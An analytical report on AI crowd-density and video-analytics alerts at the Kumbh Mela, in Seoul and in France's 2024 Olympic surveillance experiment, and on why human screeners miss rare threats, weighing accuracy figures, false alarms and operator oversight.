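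Intel's *Vehant Technologies Case Study* reports that Vehant's system monitored 660 million attendees at the Kumbh Mela. That figure describes the size of the event and is not evidence that the system was accurate.

### The crush of 29 January 2025

Before dawn on 29 January, ahead of one of the main bathing rites, a crush near the meeting point of the rivers killed at least 30 people and injured more than 90, according to The Tribune. Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* (2025) put the death toll at nearly 40. A police official told Context that a second crush began across the river while officers were rushing to the first, with few police there to control it.

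Under the control centre's procedure for dangerous crowding, an alert appeared on operators' screens when the density at a place passed a preset threshold. The operators interpreted the alert and informed radio teams, who passed the information to officers on the ground. Those officers then diverted pilgrims under one of 13 contingency schemes. Each handover took time and gave someone a chance to misjudge or overlook the alert.

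The main evidence on what happened that night is a statement to Context by a senior administrative official who asked not to be named. He said the cameras had sent "timely alerts on crowd surge from every junction", but that there were too few police to prevent the jam. If he is right, the software detected the danger and the response failed. But he is a single source, and he worked for an administration that had promoted the technology and was being criticised for the deaths. His statement leaves open when the alerts came, what densities they showed, who received them and what orders followed.

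Alerts from every junction may also have been of little use. An operator with a limited number of officers needs to know which place is the most dangerous, and simultaneous alerts don't identify it, even if they are all correct.

In The Tribune, Kumar instead emphasized that the crowd was bigger than expected and that pilgrims had broken through barriers. He also hoped to revise the alert thresholds after the festival. That could mean that alerts came too late or that there were too many of them, so it isn't an admission that the software failed. The government had planned, according to its statement, to run the headcount from 3 am to 7 pm, so an investigator would also need to establish whether the cameras were counting when the crush began. The anonymous official's account implies that at least the alerts were working.

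This evidence is too thin to blame the deaths on the software or to show that the software worked. Settling the question would require the alert log, the radio traffic and the recorded video. The changes officials described afterwards were to the response. They said they applied the operating procedures more carefully and made more frequent announcements to the crowd.

### Density levels in Seoul

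In October 2022, a crush in a narrow, sloping alley in Seoul's Itaewon nightlife district killed 159 people during Halloween celebrations. People in the crowd had warned the police beforehand. Call transcripts published by Reuters include a 21:10 call from a person who expected everyone there to be crushed. The police had these warnings without needing any software, but did not act on them effectively.

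Seoul's city government responded with cameras that estimate the number of people per square metre. It introduced them for Halloween 2023 and planned 909 cameras in 71 places by the end of that year. By October 2026 it had 1,094. The newspaper reporter 조, in *서울시, 올해 핼러윈부터 인파 밀집 감지해 사고 막는다*, gives the usual alert levels:

| Level | People per square metre | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | 2 to 3 | The district |
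| Alert | 3 to 4 | The district |
| Serious | 5 | The district, the city, police and fire services |

A city official told 조 that the serious level is the point at which staff should intervene on the ground to prevent an accident, and does not mean that one is happening.

Alert levels vary between districts. In Mapo, which includes the Hongdae nightlife area, a 2022 response manual set the level at 4 to 5 people per square metre, according to smartcity.go.kr's *서울시 성탄절·연말연시 안전관리 강화* (2022). The city's plan for Halloween 2026 set the automatic alarm at 5 to 6, according to 김's *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'…서울시, 인파 밀집 14곳 집중관리* (2026). In a 30-square-metre alley, the difference between 5 and 6 people per square metre is 30 people.

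### From an alert to an order

At the serious level, a siren and a flashing light alert the district's camera operators and the city's disaster staff. The software also sends the density, time, location and a still picture to the city, police and fire services. Recipients can use the picture to judge whether the reported density is plausible.

Operators depend heavily on the software to choose what they look at. Yongsan, the district that contains Itaewon, has 218 AI cameras in 59 places. When one of them detects a dangerous density, its video moves to the front of the control-room display, according to 세계일보's *핼러윈 안전관리 총력”…용산구, AI CCTV 218대 가동*. Operators no longer have to search every screen, but a crowd that the software under-counts doesn't get this priority, so they are less likely to notice the mistake.

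Yongsan has a partial safeguard. When the interior ministry's separate crowd-warning system sends an alert, operators check the place on camera, even if the district's own software has raised no alarm.

Several agencies share the power to control the crowd. Police may make a stretch of street entry-only or exit-only, or stop more people from coming in, according to 서울신문's *핼러윈 앞둔 이태원·홍대… 경찰 4600명 투입해 인파 관리* (2026). As the crowd grows, they first clear illegally parked cars and obstacles, then close part of the road while keeping a lane for ambulances, and finally close the whole road to all vehicles. The city can send emergency text messages, and it works with the police and the metro operator to close station entrances or have trains skip the stop.

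These measures can cause trouble if the alert is wrong. Having trains skip a station stops more people from arriving by train, but also prevents people from leaving that way. Blocking one street pushes people into others. An official therefore has good reason to check an alert before giving the order, even though checking delays the response.

Responsibility was also unclear when the system began. In October 2023, the police had still not finished a manual defining their role at gatherings without an organiser, such as Halloween in Itaewon. They and the interior ministry said that other guidelines and the disaster law had to change first (장 and 김, *90명 몰린 골목, AI가 “해산하세요” 경고… 참사 재발 막는 서울시*).

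### What drills and records reveal

Seoul held a public drill near Konkuk University on 25 October 2023. About 150 volunteers took part, according to SCMP's *South Korea Halloween crush*. The organisers put 90, 120 and then 150 people in a 30-square-metre alley to create densities of 3, 4 and 5 people per square metre. Loudspeakers broadcast instructions to disperse, and at the highest density police and firefighters moved in.

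According to 장 and 김, the scenario began with two passers-by phoning the emergency services. The drill therefore tested mainly whether the agencies could pass on a warning and respond to it. The organisers knew how many people were in the alley, so they could also have tested the software by comparing that number with the camera's reading at each level. Neither newspaper reports such a comparison.

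At a city council audit in November 2026, Councillor Ham Dae-geon cited 102 reports and detections from the crowd cameras between the start of 2025 and September 2026 (류, 2026, *함대건 서울시의원 “서울시 재난안전관리, 형식적 점검 넘어 실질적 예방대책 마련해야”*). For some of them, the record of action taken contained only a note that the crowd was small or that there was no safety manager. Ham questioned whether anyone had properly checked the scene.

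The total is about one entry every six days for the whole city, so alarms probably didn't overwhelm operators. An entry that describes the crowd as small could be a false alarm or a real but brief concentration that dispersed before someone looked. The stored picture might show which it was. Like any record of alarms, the log leaves out dangerous crowds that the cameras missed.

Ham also criticised the distribution of the cameras, with 167 in Guro district and nine in Mapo. On Halloween night in 2026, up to 130,000 people gathered in Hongdae, according to 서울신문's *[포착] 13만명 바글바글 “핼러윈 즐길래” 홍대에 몰렸다… 이태원도 3만명 인파* (2026). About 30,000 went to Itaewon, where the district sent emergency texts and announced that trains would skip the station. There was no major accident in either place.

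That outcome is weak evidence that the software worked, because the city had also closed roads, set up one-way walking lanes and deployed thousands of staff, any of which could have prevented a crush. It is also unclear whether a camera alarm or an official's own judgement prompted the texts.

The same evening, a drone show elsewhere in Seoul attracted about 35,000 people. Councillor Kang Shin-wook saw severe crowding afterwards at a junction on the way home, where people could not all cross before the lights changed. 류 reports in *강신욱 서울시의원 “하인리히 법칙 잊었나… 3만 5000명 몰린 뚝섬 드론쇼, 아찔한 귀갓길* that the city admitted its safety plan had left the junction out. An accurate counter would therefore have made no difference there. Kang argued that the lack of an accident didn't prove the event had been safe.

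### How an under-count delays an alarm

Software that under-counts dense crowds, as all three programs did on the fullest Hajj video, also delays density alarms. If a system misses 30% of the people present, it reports a true density of 6 people per square metre as 4.2 (6 × 0.7), which is too low to trigger an alarm set at 5.

In general, the alarm sounds only when

true density ≥ alarm setting / (1 − share of people missed).

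For an alarm set at 5, this gives:

| Share of people missed | True density when the alarm sounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 |
| 50% | 10.0 |

The crowd researcher Mehdi Moussaïd estimated that the density at Itaewon was as high as 8 to 10 people per square metre, according to iDigHardware, which cites the Washington Post. At such densities, a system that missed 30% of the people would have raised an alarm late, and one that missed half might never have raised it.

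In the 30-square-metre alley from the drill, the alarm should sound when 150 people are present. If the system misses 30% of people, the alarm sounds at about 215. If the crowd grows by ten people a minute, the warning comes six and a half minutes late, and the police then have to enter a much denser crowd.

Seoul's lower levels reduce this risk. A reading of 4.2 is already above the usual range for the alert level, so district staff should be responding. But the police and fire services would not yet receive the automatic notification.

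Lowering the alarm setting from 5 to 3.5 would correct the error exactly if the software always missed 30% of people. If it counted almost everyone in thinner crowds, the alarm would go off at a true density of about 3.5, and staff would go to many places where they weren't needed.

A density reading can also be too low even when every person has been counted. Suppose a camera covers 60 square metres of street. Half of that area holds 7 people per square metre and the other half holds 1. The average is 4, so an alarm set at 5 does not sound although part of the crowd is in danger. Calculating the density for smaller areas would avoid this.

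### When trends help

Supporters of imperfect counters can reply that operators mainly need to know whether a crowd is growing, and a constant error doesn't hide that. If the software always misses 30%, a rise in density from 3 to 6 appears as a rise from 2.1 to 4.2. Both double, so an alarm that responds to rapid growth would still work. Comparing one bathing day at the Kumbh with another is reasonable for the same reason, as long as the cameras and method stay the same.

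The reply fails if the share of people missed increases with density. The figures below are invented to illustrate this:

| True density | Share missed | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 30% | 3.5 |
| 7 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 8 | 60% | 3.2 |

The reading rises, stays level while the crowd becomes much denser, and then falls. Two of the programs tested on Hajj video behaved roughly this way.

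Trends have other limits even when the error is constant. A crowd that stays at 6 people per square metre for an hour shows no growth but remains dangerous. Nightfall or a dirty lens can change the reading while the crowd stays the same. When people break through a barrier, as Kumar described at the Kumbh, density may rise too fast for a trend to give useful warning.

Before relying on trends, a city could test its cameras with a staged crowd like the one in the Seoul drill, raising the density step by step and checking that the reading rises each time. For safety, volunteers would have to stop well short of the densities at Itaewon, so the test could not rule out that the reading falls as a crowd gets denser than that. Seoul also estimates crowds from mobile phone signals, which would help there because they can be detected even when people block the camera's view of one another. These estimates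 cover wider areas and can't show which alley is full, but if they rise while the camera reading falls, an operator has good reason to look at the video or send someone to the scene.

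## Crowd and object alerts at the Paris Olympics

France has figures on how many crowd alarms were false in its experiment with camera software, which the published records from Prayagraj and Seoul don't show. The figures exist because the 2023 law that authorised the experiment also required an evaluation. Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, two transport companies and the city of Cannes used the software at 33 public events, including the Olympic and Paralympic Games. At its largest, the experiment covered about 70 places and 800 cameras.

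The fullest account is the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). The committee included members of parliament, academics, a judge and representatives of the organisations that used the software. It visited control rooms and questioned operators, but the figures came from those organisations, each of which classified alerts in its own way.

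### What the software could look for

Transport companies and local authorities already used such software before 2023, although its legality was uncertain, according to the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament. The law of 19 May 2023 allowed it as an experiment, and only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It covered the venues, their surroundings and the public transport serving them. A decree listed eight things that the software could look for:

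- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a restricted area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd movement, such as a sudden rush
- too high a density of people
- a fire

The law banned facial recognition, other biometric identification and any link to other files of personal data. The software could therefore flag an unattended suitcase but could not search the footage for its owner. An alert alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual, and people had to remain in control of the software at all times. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to approve each use, and each approval lasted a month at most.

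The interior ministry also excluded software that learns while in use. The suppliers trained their programs beforehand, and the programs' ability to recognise things barely changed afterwards. Later improvements came mainly from better-placed cameras, better settings and more experienced operators. Wintics supplied the Paris police, the Paris transport operator RATP and the national rail company SNCF, so most of the results concern its product. Its competitor Videtics supplied Cannes.

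### How operators checked the alerts

RATP's operators worked in a separate room. When an alert arrived, they looked at the video and, if necessary, at neighbouring cameras. When they were unsure, two operators checked together. If they thought the alert might be real, they called the security control post, which decided whether to send staff. SNCF instead sent alerts to its operators' usual video system, where they could view any of 11,000 station cameras in the Paris region. In Cannes, one municipal police officer per shift handled the alerts at a separate computer.

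Training was short. RATP's operators had about an hour on the software, plus some instruction on data protection. The Paris police gave a two-hour course on settings and record-keeping. SNCF held three two-hour sessions, including one on ethics, which the decree did not require. Videtics trained the Cannes officers for a day before each event. The Comité d'évaluation later asked whether compulsory training should cover how operators ought to treat the software's alerts.

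The Paris police found that handling alerts required a full-time operator. Alerts made no sound, so the operator had to keep watching the screen, and had to record each alert by hand in a spreadsheet.

### The results by user

The table gives the main results that the Comité d'évaluation published. The share correct is the positive predictive value from the first section.

| User and period | Alert for | True | False | Share correct | Relevant in practice |
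|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Restricted area | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Density | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 102 | 168 | 38% | 21 |
| SNCF, six events | Restricted area | 660 | 233 | 74% | – |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 206 | 423 | 33% | – |
| Police, Paralympics | Density | 359 | 42 | 90% | – |
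| Police, Paralympics | Wrong way | 21 | 0 | 100% | – |
| Police, Paralympics | Fire | 4 | 3 | 57% | – |
| Police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 | 100% | – |

Most alerts for crowd density, restricted areas and people going the wrong way were correct, while most alerts for abandoned objects were false. This pattern held at both transport companies, so it probably doesn't depend on how either one classified its alerts.

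The last column is harder to compare. RATP's figures add up to 14, the number of alerts that its operators passed to the control post. SNCF counted objects that were worth checking because their contents were hidden, such as suitcases or opaque rubbish bags. None of its 21 relevant alerts at the Olympics led to an intervention. The Paris police gave no breakdown, but reported that 55 of their 431 detections at the Paralympics led the control room to act. They kept no statistics during the Olympics, saying that officers were not yet familiar enough with the software.

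A single incident could produce several alerts. RATP's software could send a new alert for the same camera and zone after 30 seconds, so a maintenance worker who spent ten minutes in a tunnel could set off about twenty. The 1,222 correct alerts for restricted areas may therefore have involved far fewer people.

SNCF reported 989 alerts at the Olympics, more than 80% of them correct, but its own figures show that at most 78% can have been. Over the six events, SNCF recorded 893 alerts for restricted areas, of which 233 were false. The Olympics accounted for 714 of the 893. Even if all 179 alerts from the other events were false, the remaining 54 false alerts must have come from the Olympics. Adding the 168 false alerts for abandoned objects gives at least 222 false alerts, or 22% of the 989.

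The worst results came from the Cannes film festival in May 2024, where 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms in 13 days. That is an average of two a minute, day and night, for the one officer on duty at a time. Officers handled 25,639 of them, or one every 44 seconds on average, and none required anyone to go to the scene. They did not get to the other 11,555, which could have included alarms for real dangers.

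RATP's 300 video feeds together produced about 104 alerts a day during the Olympics, or roughly one per feed every three days. Each camera in Cannes produced about 168 a day. The comparison shows how much the operator's workload can vary under the same law, but it doesn't show that one company's software was better, because the products and places were different.

### Correct alerts that were no use

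The Comité d'évaluation separates two kinds of false alarm. A technical false alarm is a mistake by the software, such as identifying a bench as a suitcase. An operational false alarm is a correct detection that is of no use to the operator, such as detecting an authorised worker on the tracks. The "false" column in the table includes only technical false alarms.

SNCF's abandoned-object detection produced 270 alerts during the Olympics. Of these, 168 were technical false alarms, 81 correctly identified unattended objects that turned out to be cleaning or maintenance equipment, and 21 were relevant. The positive predictive value is 38% if an alert only has to be technically correct, and 8% if it also has to be relevant.

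Some alerts could be counted as either true or false. Suppose a suitcase appears alone on the screen for a minute while its owner stands just outside the picture. The software has correctly detected a suitcase with nobody visible beside it, but the suitcase isn't abandoned. If one company counted this as a true alert and another as a false one, they would report different accuracy for the same performance.

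Whether a correct alert is useful also depends on who is already at the scene. RATP says operators passed on so few correct alerts because it had many staff in its stations during the Games. The same alerts could have mattered in an empty station.

Technical false alarms call for better training images, camera positions or detection zones. Operational ones can often be avoided by switching off an analysis while a maintenance crew is at work. SNCF's operators asked for a way to do this, but they could not pause a camera or change a zone themselves, and changes required an interior ministry representative to be present. Operators therefore had to recheck recurring alerts even when they knew the cause.

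### Why the software made mistakes

The Paris police found that the software had trouble counting tightly packed people from their high cameras. Users often mount cameras high to protect them from theft and damage, but people then appear small and at a steep angle. Density detection also got worse when a camera was too close to the crowd to show whole bodies. The software generally worked better in corridors and other enclosed spaces than in the open.

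Perspective caused many of the false alerts for restricted areas. An operator marks a zone on a flat image, where the head and chest of a person standing on the platform may overlap the tracks. The software can then report someone on the tracks. A smaller zone reduces these errors, but it may miss a person sitting on the edge of the platform, who is in danger. At SNCF, passengers getting on and off trains also set off alerts because the software did not separate the outline of the train from the tracks.

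Abandoned-object alerts were affected more than other alerts when people's bodies were hidden from view. If luggage covered the owner's legs, or the owner was sitting down or wore clothes similar in colour to the floor, the software could miss the owner and report the luggage as abandoned. It could also miss a bag that really was abandoned, because it could not identify people and could mistake any passer-by standing near the bag for its owner. Detection worked best when the area around the bag was empty, which is unusual in a busy station.

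Of SNCF's 168 false alerts for abandoned objects, 94 came from station furniture and 35 from surroundings such as puddles, reflections and light. The software also sometimes classified people, including homeless people, as objects when they were sitting or standing still. The Comité d'évaluation found no discriminatory use of the system, but warned that this error could draw more attention to homeless people if someone misused the software.

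Many of these faults appeared because conditions had changed since calibration, when staff choose the zones and thresholds for each camera and test them on the real scene. Staff calibrated the Olympic cameras in fine weather, but heavy rain fell at the start of the Games, and some cameras had to be switched off. At the Gare du Nord, new furniture for the Games and puddles from the rain both caused false alerts.

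Users also had little time to calibrate the software. The Paris police first used it at events that lasted less than three days. Cannes had four days before the festival because a representative of the interior ministry had to be present. RATP had ten days before the Olympics. A long calibration lets staff see the same place in rain, at night and when it is crowded. The law made a long calibration difficult because it tied the software's use to particular events.

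Two functions were too unreliable to be of much use. The fire detector reacted to car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunrise or sunset. The detector for people who had fallen could not reliably distinguish them from people who had sat or lain down on purpose, and in Cannes it identified a kerb as a person. The Paris police tried this function during calibration but did not use it live.

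### The firearm tests in Cannes

Only Cannes tested weapon detection. Wintics had decided not to offer it because it did not consider its software good enough.

At the film festival, the Videtics software raised many false alarms when people stretched out an arm or scratched their nose. It also missed some of the guns that police officers were carrying, especially those worn close to the body. These guns were real targets known to be present, which the other tests mostly lacked. But the Comité d'évaluation does not report how many armed officers passed the cameras, so the hit rate cannot be calculated.

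The results improved later that year at the city's Christmas market, where the cameras were lower and staff had more time to adjust the settings with the supplier. The software now detected the rifles of soldiers on patrol, as well as toy guns. Bag straps and pushchairs still caused many false alarms.

After a weapon alert at the market's funfair, officers went to the scene and found a blunt replica sword that someone had won at a stall. It was the only alert in the Cannes tests that led to a check on the ground. The software had correctly flagged an object that looked like a weapon, but officers had to see it in person to establish that it was harmless.

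Soldiers carry large rifles openly across their chests, so detecting those rifles is weak evidence that the software would detect a pistol in an attacker's hand. The software can't detect a weapon under a coat. Once an attacker draws a gun, police would have to arrive very quickly for the alert to prevent harm. Cannes nevertheless hopes to use the software in areas affected by drug trafficking.

### When a high threshold hides the result

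After the festival, Cannes raised its alarm thresholds to reduce the number of alerts. Officers found the new workload much more manageable. Other users had chosen high thresholds from the start to avoid distracting their operators.

Density alerts were typically set to trigger when a zone held more than ten people and more than 5 per square metre, about the same density as Seoul's serious level. Software that under-counts packed crowds, as the programs in the Hajj test did, would trigger the alert late. No density alert occurred at the Cannes festival. SNCF had five during the Olympics and reported that all were correct, a positive predictive value of 100%. But even if only 55% of such alerts were correct in the long run, five in a row would all be correct about 5% of the time.

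There is even less evidence on crowd movements. RATP set the speed needed to trigger an alert so high that its software raised none during the Games, though it had raised one earlier at a Taylor Swift concert. SNCF recorded two alerts in the whole experiment, the police recorded two at the Paralympics, and Cannes recorded none at its festival. One of SNCF's alerts was for people who were just walking in the same direction.

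RATP may have received no alerts because no dangerous movement took place, because one took place below the speed threshold, or because the software failed. The threshold saved operators time, but it also removed the evidence needed to judge whether the detector worked.

The Comité d'évaluation first lists crowd movements among the functions with broadly satisfactory performance, but then describes the results as uncertain and hard to assess. The second judgement fits the figures better.

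Rerunning the software on recorded video at a lower threshold would have shown the detections that the high threshold had excluded, without disturbing anyone at work. But the law allowed only real-time analysis, and RATP kept its recordings for 24 hours. RATP also considered having staff act out a crowd movement in a closed station, but dropped the idea because it was unsure whether the law permitted it.

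### Few attempts to find misses

The Comité d'évaluation repeatedly asked users to watch a sample of the video for events that had caused no alert, but only some did, and only occasionally. It also wanted staff to leave bags, enter restricted areas and simulate fires in front of the cameras.

SNCF compared its control post's incident reports with the places and times the software was monitoring. It found no reported incident that the software should have detected. However, a person who crossed the tracks unseen would not appear in either record.

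The same search also revealed a gap in camera coverage. On 30 July 2024, crowding caused difficulties at the Gare de Lyon, a major Paris station, but none of the cameras set up there for density detection had a view in which the software could have detected it. This does not count as a miss by the software, but it left passengers no better protected than a miss would have.

The Paris police carried out no such tests of their own. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing venue east of Paris, committee members saw that the software had detected two police patrols in a restricted area and asked whether it had missed any others. The police eventually checked and found that there had been only two that day. Two patrols are too few to estimate the hit rate, because software that missed half of all patrols would still have detected both one time in four. But the example does show that a useful check can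 take little effort, since the police already knew where their patrols had been.

### Should operators see what triggered an alert?

An alert showed the operator which camera it came from and what kind of event the software had detected, but did not mark the event's location in the image. Both products could display such a mark during calibration, but not in live use.

RATP would have liked its operators to see the mark. SNCF preferred its own operators to examine the picture without being influenced by the software, and the Cannes police also stressed that officers should search actively. SNCF's operators reported that without the mark they sometimes had trouble finding what had caused an alert. But one of them told the Comité d'évaluation that false alerts didn't bother him because he always understood the reason for them.

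CNCDH (2024), France's national advisory commission on human rights, offers an argument for SNCF's position. It warned of automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's recommendations, and feared that the operator would carry out the machine's instructions instead of controlling it. With an unmarked image, the operator at least has to find the danger before confirming it.

But hiding the mark can also make a false alert harder to reject. If the operator sees a rectangle around a puddle, they can dismiss the alert at once. Without the rectangle, they have to search a crowded platform for a bag that doesn't exist, and can't be sure whether the software was wrong or the bag is hard to see. With two alerts a minute, as in Cannes, they don't have time for that search.

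One solution would be to show the mark only after the operator has recorded a first judgement, so that the operator searches independently but can still discover the software's mistake. Saving the mark would also help auditors. SNCF neither displayed nor stored it, so a later reviewer had to guess why the software had raised an alert.

The experiment could have compared the two arrangements by giving some operators marked images and others unmarked ones, but nobody did this, so the disagreement is still a matter of opinion.

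### Two readings of the evidence

The government body that coordinated the Games, the Délégation interministérielle aux Jeux olympiques et paralympiques, considers the software's performance proven for restricted areas, wrong-way movement, density and crowd movements. The head of the Paris police told parliament he strongly favoured continuing. Both transport companies wanted to keep the software, and five of the six SNCF operators who answered an internal survey wanted the tests to continue.

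Supporters of the software have to account for the small number of interventions. SNCF had seven in the whole experiment, six for people in restricted areas and one for an abandoned object. The Paris police had one that the Comité d'évaluation attributes to the software. RATP claims 62 operational interventions, but the committee describes these as cases passed to the control post, only a few of which led staff to intervene. The software contracts cost about €886,000.

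Supporters reply, with good evidence, that the Games were a poor test because police, soldiers and volunteers were everywhere. At one stadium, an AI camera covered a side entrance where police officers were already checking everyone. But at Vaires-sur-Marne, the software monitored a large uninhabited island with no permanent patrols. Officers there learned something new from an alert, could use drones to help check it, and could reach the place quickly by bicycle.

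This suggests that the software is most useful where there are too few people to watch an area but enough to respond. SNCF chose its stations on that basis. It left out those near the Stade de France, where there were plenty of staff, and those where nobody could have arrived in time. But the prediction of many more useful alerts on ordinary days has not been tested, because the law did not allow the software to be used then.

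Critics doubt that the benefits justify the surveillance. One digital-rights association told the Comité d'évaluation that the software was of negligible use and that the Games were a pretext for introducing it. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, feared that operators would rely on the software and stop looking for danger themselves, and that the authorities might cut staff on the ground. Both associations argued that analysing a person's body shape or gait amounts to processing biometric data.

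RATP's operators received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics and passed on 14, so there is no sign that they complied too readily with the alerts. This is limited evidence, however, because many of the alerts were obviously harmless and staff were often already at the scene. Rarer and more convincing false alerts would be harder to dismiss.

The experiment did not measure whether operators come to rely on the alerts and stop looking for themselves, as some fear. Measuring this would have required incidents that appeared on camera but caused no alert, and a record of whether operators noticed them. The lack of data on incidents the software missed therefore leaves a gap in the evidence about the operators as well as the software.

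The evidence favors supporters on detecting people in restricted areas. On abandoned objects, the results so far support the critics' doubts, although the need is real. An average of 14,000 abandoned objects a year force SNCF to set up a security perimeter, and finding an owner quickly could avoid many of the resulting delays. Almost no evidence supports the claim that performance is proven for crowd movements. The Comité d'évaluation found no breach of civil liberties in the trials, but concluded that one experiment with so few products could not settle the general value of AI in video surveillance.

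### The extension to 2030

The original experiment ended on 31 March 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. In August 2026 a new law extended it to the end of 2030, the year France hosts the Winter Olympics. The coordinating body for the Paris Games had argued that the software would suit the Winter Games' large unfenced mountain areas, which resemble Vaires-sur-Marne more than a city stadium. But mountain weather would bring conditions that were absent in 2024, and calibration in clear weather would be a poor guide to the software's performance in heavy snow.

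Under the 2023 law, a prefect "may" suspend or end an authorisation when the conditions that justified it no longer apply. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French laws comply with the constitution, had accepted this only on the understanding that the prefect must then end the authorisation immediately. For example, if a competition finishes early and the risk has passed, the analysis of camera footage has to stop, even if the authorisation has two weeks left.

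## Why screeners miss rare items and how their attention is tested

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of every bag, almost none of which hold a real gun or bomb. People miss something more often when it is rare than when it is common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A screener's hit rate therefore depends partly on how often threats appear, and a test with many threats can overstate the screener's hit rate on the job.

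### Misses increase as targets become rarer

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had 12 volunteers look for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In another test, which used several kinds of target, the miss rate ranged from 11% for the most common kind to 52% for the rarest. Wolfe's group later used realistic baggage X-rays and found that participants missed 20% of targets when half the bags held one, and 46% when 2% did.

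Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, had new US screeners search five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, threats were common only in the fourth set. The screeners detected threats better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again. Practice could explain part of this, since the screeners had already seen many bags.

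Laboratory tests would need too many images to study items that appear once in a thousand bags. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), instead used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for 78 prohibited items in simulated X-rays. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of targets from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

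Players of the game risk nothing by missing a bomb, so their hit rates don't carry over to airports. They also had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may partly explain why they missed those items more often. But a new type of bomb would also be both rare and unfamiliar to a screener. The game also suggests that screeners who often find common targets, such as water bottles, may still miss a rare one, such as a stick of dynamite.

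### Stopping early or demanding more evidence

When targets are rare, searchers may demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, which signal detection theory describes as a stricter criterion. A screener might then see the outline of a pistol and decide that it is probably a hairdryer. Searchers may also stop looking sooner, because they usually find nothing, and miss a pistol in a part of the bag they haven't looked at.

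There is evidence of both. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people raise fewer false alarms, decide faster that no target is present, and look at fewer objects in each image. The drop in false alarms suggests a stricter criterion, although people who look at fewer objects also have fewer chances to raise one.

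Haste alone does not explain why people miss rare targets. When Wolfe's group penalised volunteers for answering too fast, the volunteers still missed many targets. The group also tested the opposite case, in which 98% of simulated bags held a target. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the finding that false alarms increased but people did not answer "target present" any faster, although they now gave that answer very often. The criterion for reporting a target can therefore shift without a matching change in speed.

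Tests that mix common and rare targets also point to the criterion. A searcher who stops early doesn't know what the unsearched part of the image contains, so stopping early should cause similar losses for common and rare targets. In the mixed test and the phone game, the losses were far greater for rare targets. Early stopping is also a poor explanation for misses in displays that keep moving, since the search has no clear end. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects it as the explanation for such displays.

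Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), proposed a third explanation, that people notice the target but have already pressed the wrong key out of habit. They had 20 young adults look for tools among everyday objects and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Pictures with a target | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
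|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Corrections removed about two-thirds of the misses at the lowest prevalence. The data are too thin to support Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves. Each volunteer saw only 20 targets at the lowest prevalence, and with ten people in a group, the test could not rule out chance as the cause of the remaining rise in misses from 4% to 10%. The objects also did not overlap, so volunteers could recognise a tool at a glance, whereas a laptop in a real bag may cover most of a gun.

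Hasty key presses are even less likely to explain misses in radiology, where Fleck and Mitroff put the usual reading time at 30 to 90 seconds per scan. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes adding 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers than six of them did when they later read all 100 cases together, half of them with cancer. The prevalence effect therefore also occurs among experts doing real work at a slower pace.

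Each cause needs a different remedy. A key that brings back the last image would help with hasty answers and takes little effort to add. Screeners who stop searching too early need to search more thoroughly. Telling screeners to be more suspicious changes their criterion, but when Sterchi and colleagues did this, eye tracking indicated that it affected how screeners judged what they saw and not how well they searched.

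Leaving aside software alarms, few remedies have worked well. Wolfe's group tried seven, including searching in pairs, and only one increased the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. In a newer approach, people point out the object most similar to a target in every image, whether or not they think a target is present. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that this greatly reduced the effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each. The method might be too slow for screeners who decide within seconds.

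### The 20-minute limit

Fatigue could add to these misses. At European checkpoints, screeners may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to Buser (2023) in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. They then take a ten-minute break or switch to another task, such as searching bags by hand. Airports that have moved X-ray screening to a separate room would like longer sessions because screeners lose time walking to and from the checkpoint.

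The limit probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance, in which people watch a screen for a simple signal. After 15 to 20 minutes, they often detect fewer signals, raise more false alarms and respond more slowly, which indicates that they have become worse at telling signals from harmless events. By contrast, in a study of four one-hour blocks that Buser cites, baggage screeners' hits, false alarms and response times all fell between the first and fourth hours. The screeners had become less inclined to call a bag suspicious, but not measurably less able to recognise a threat.

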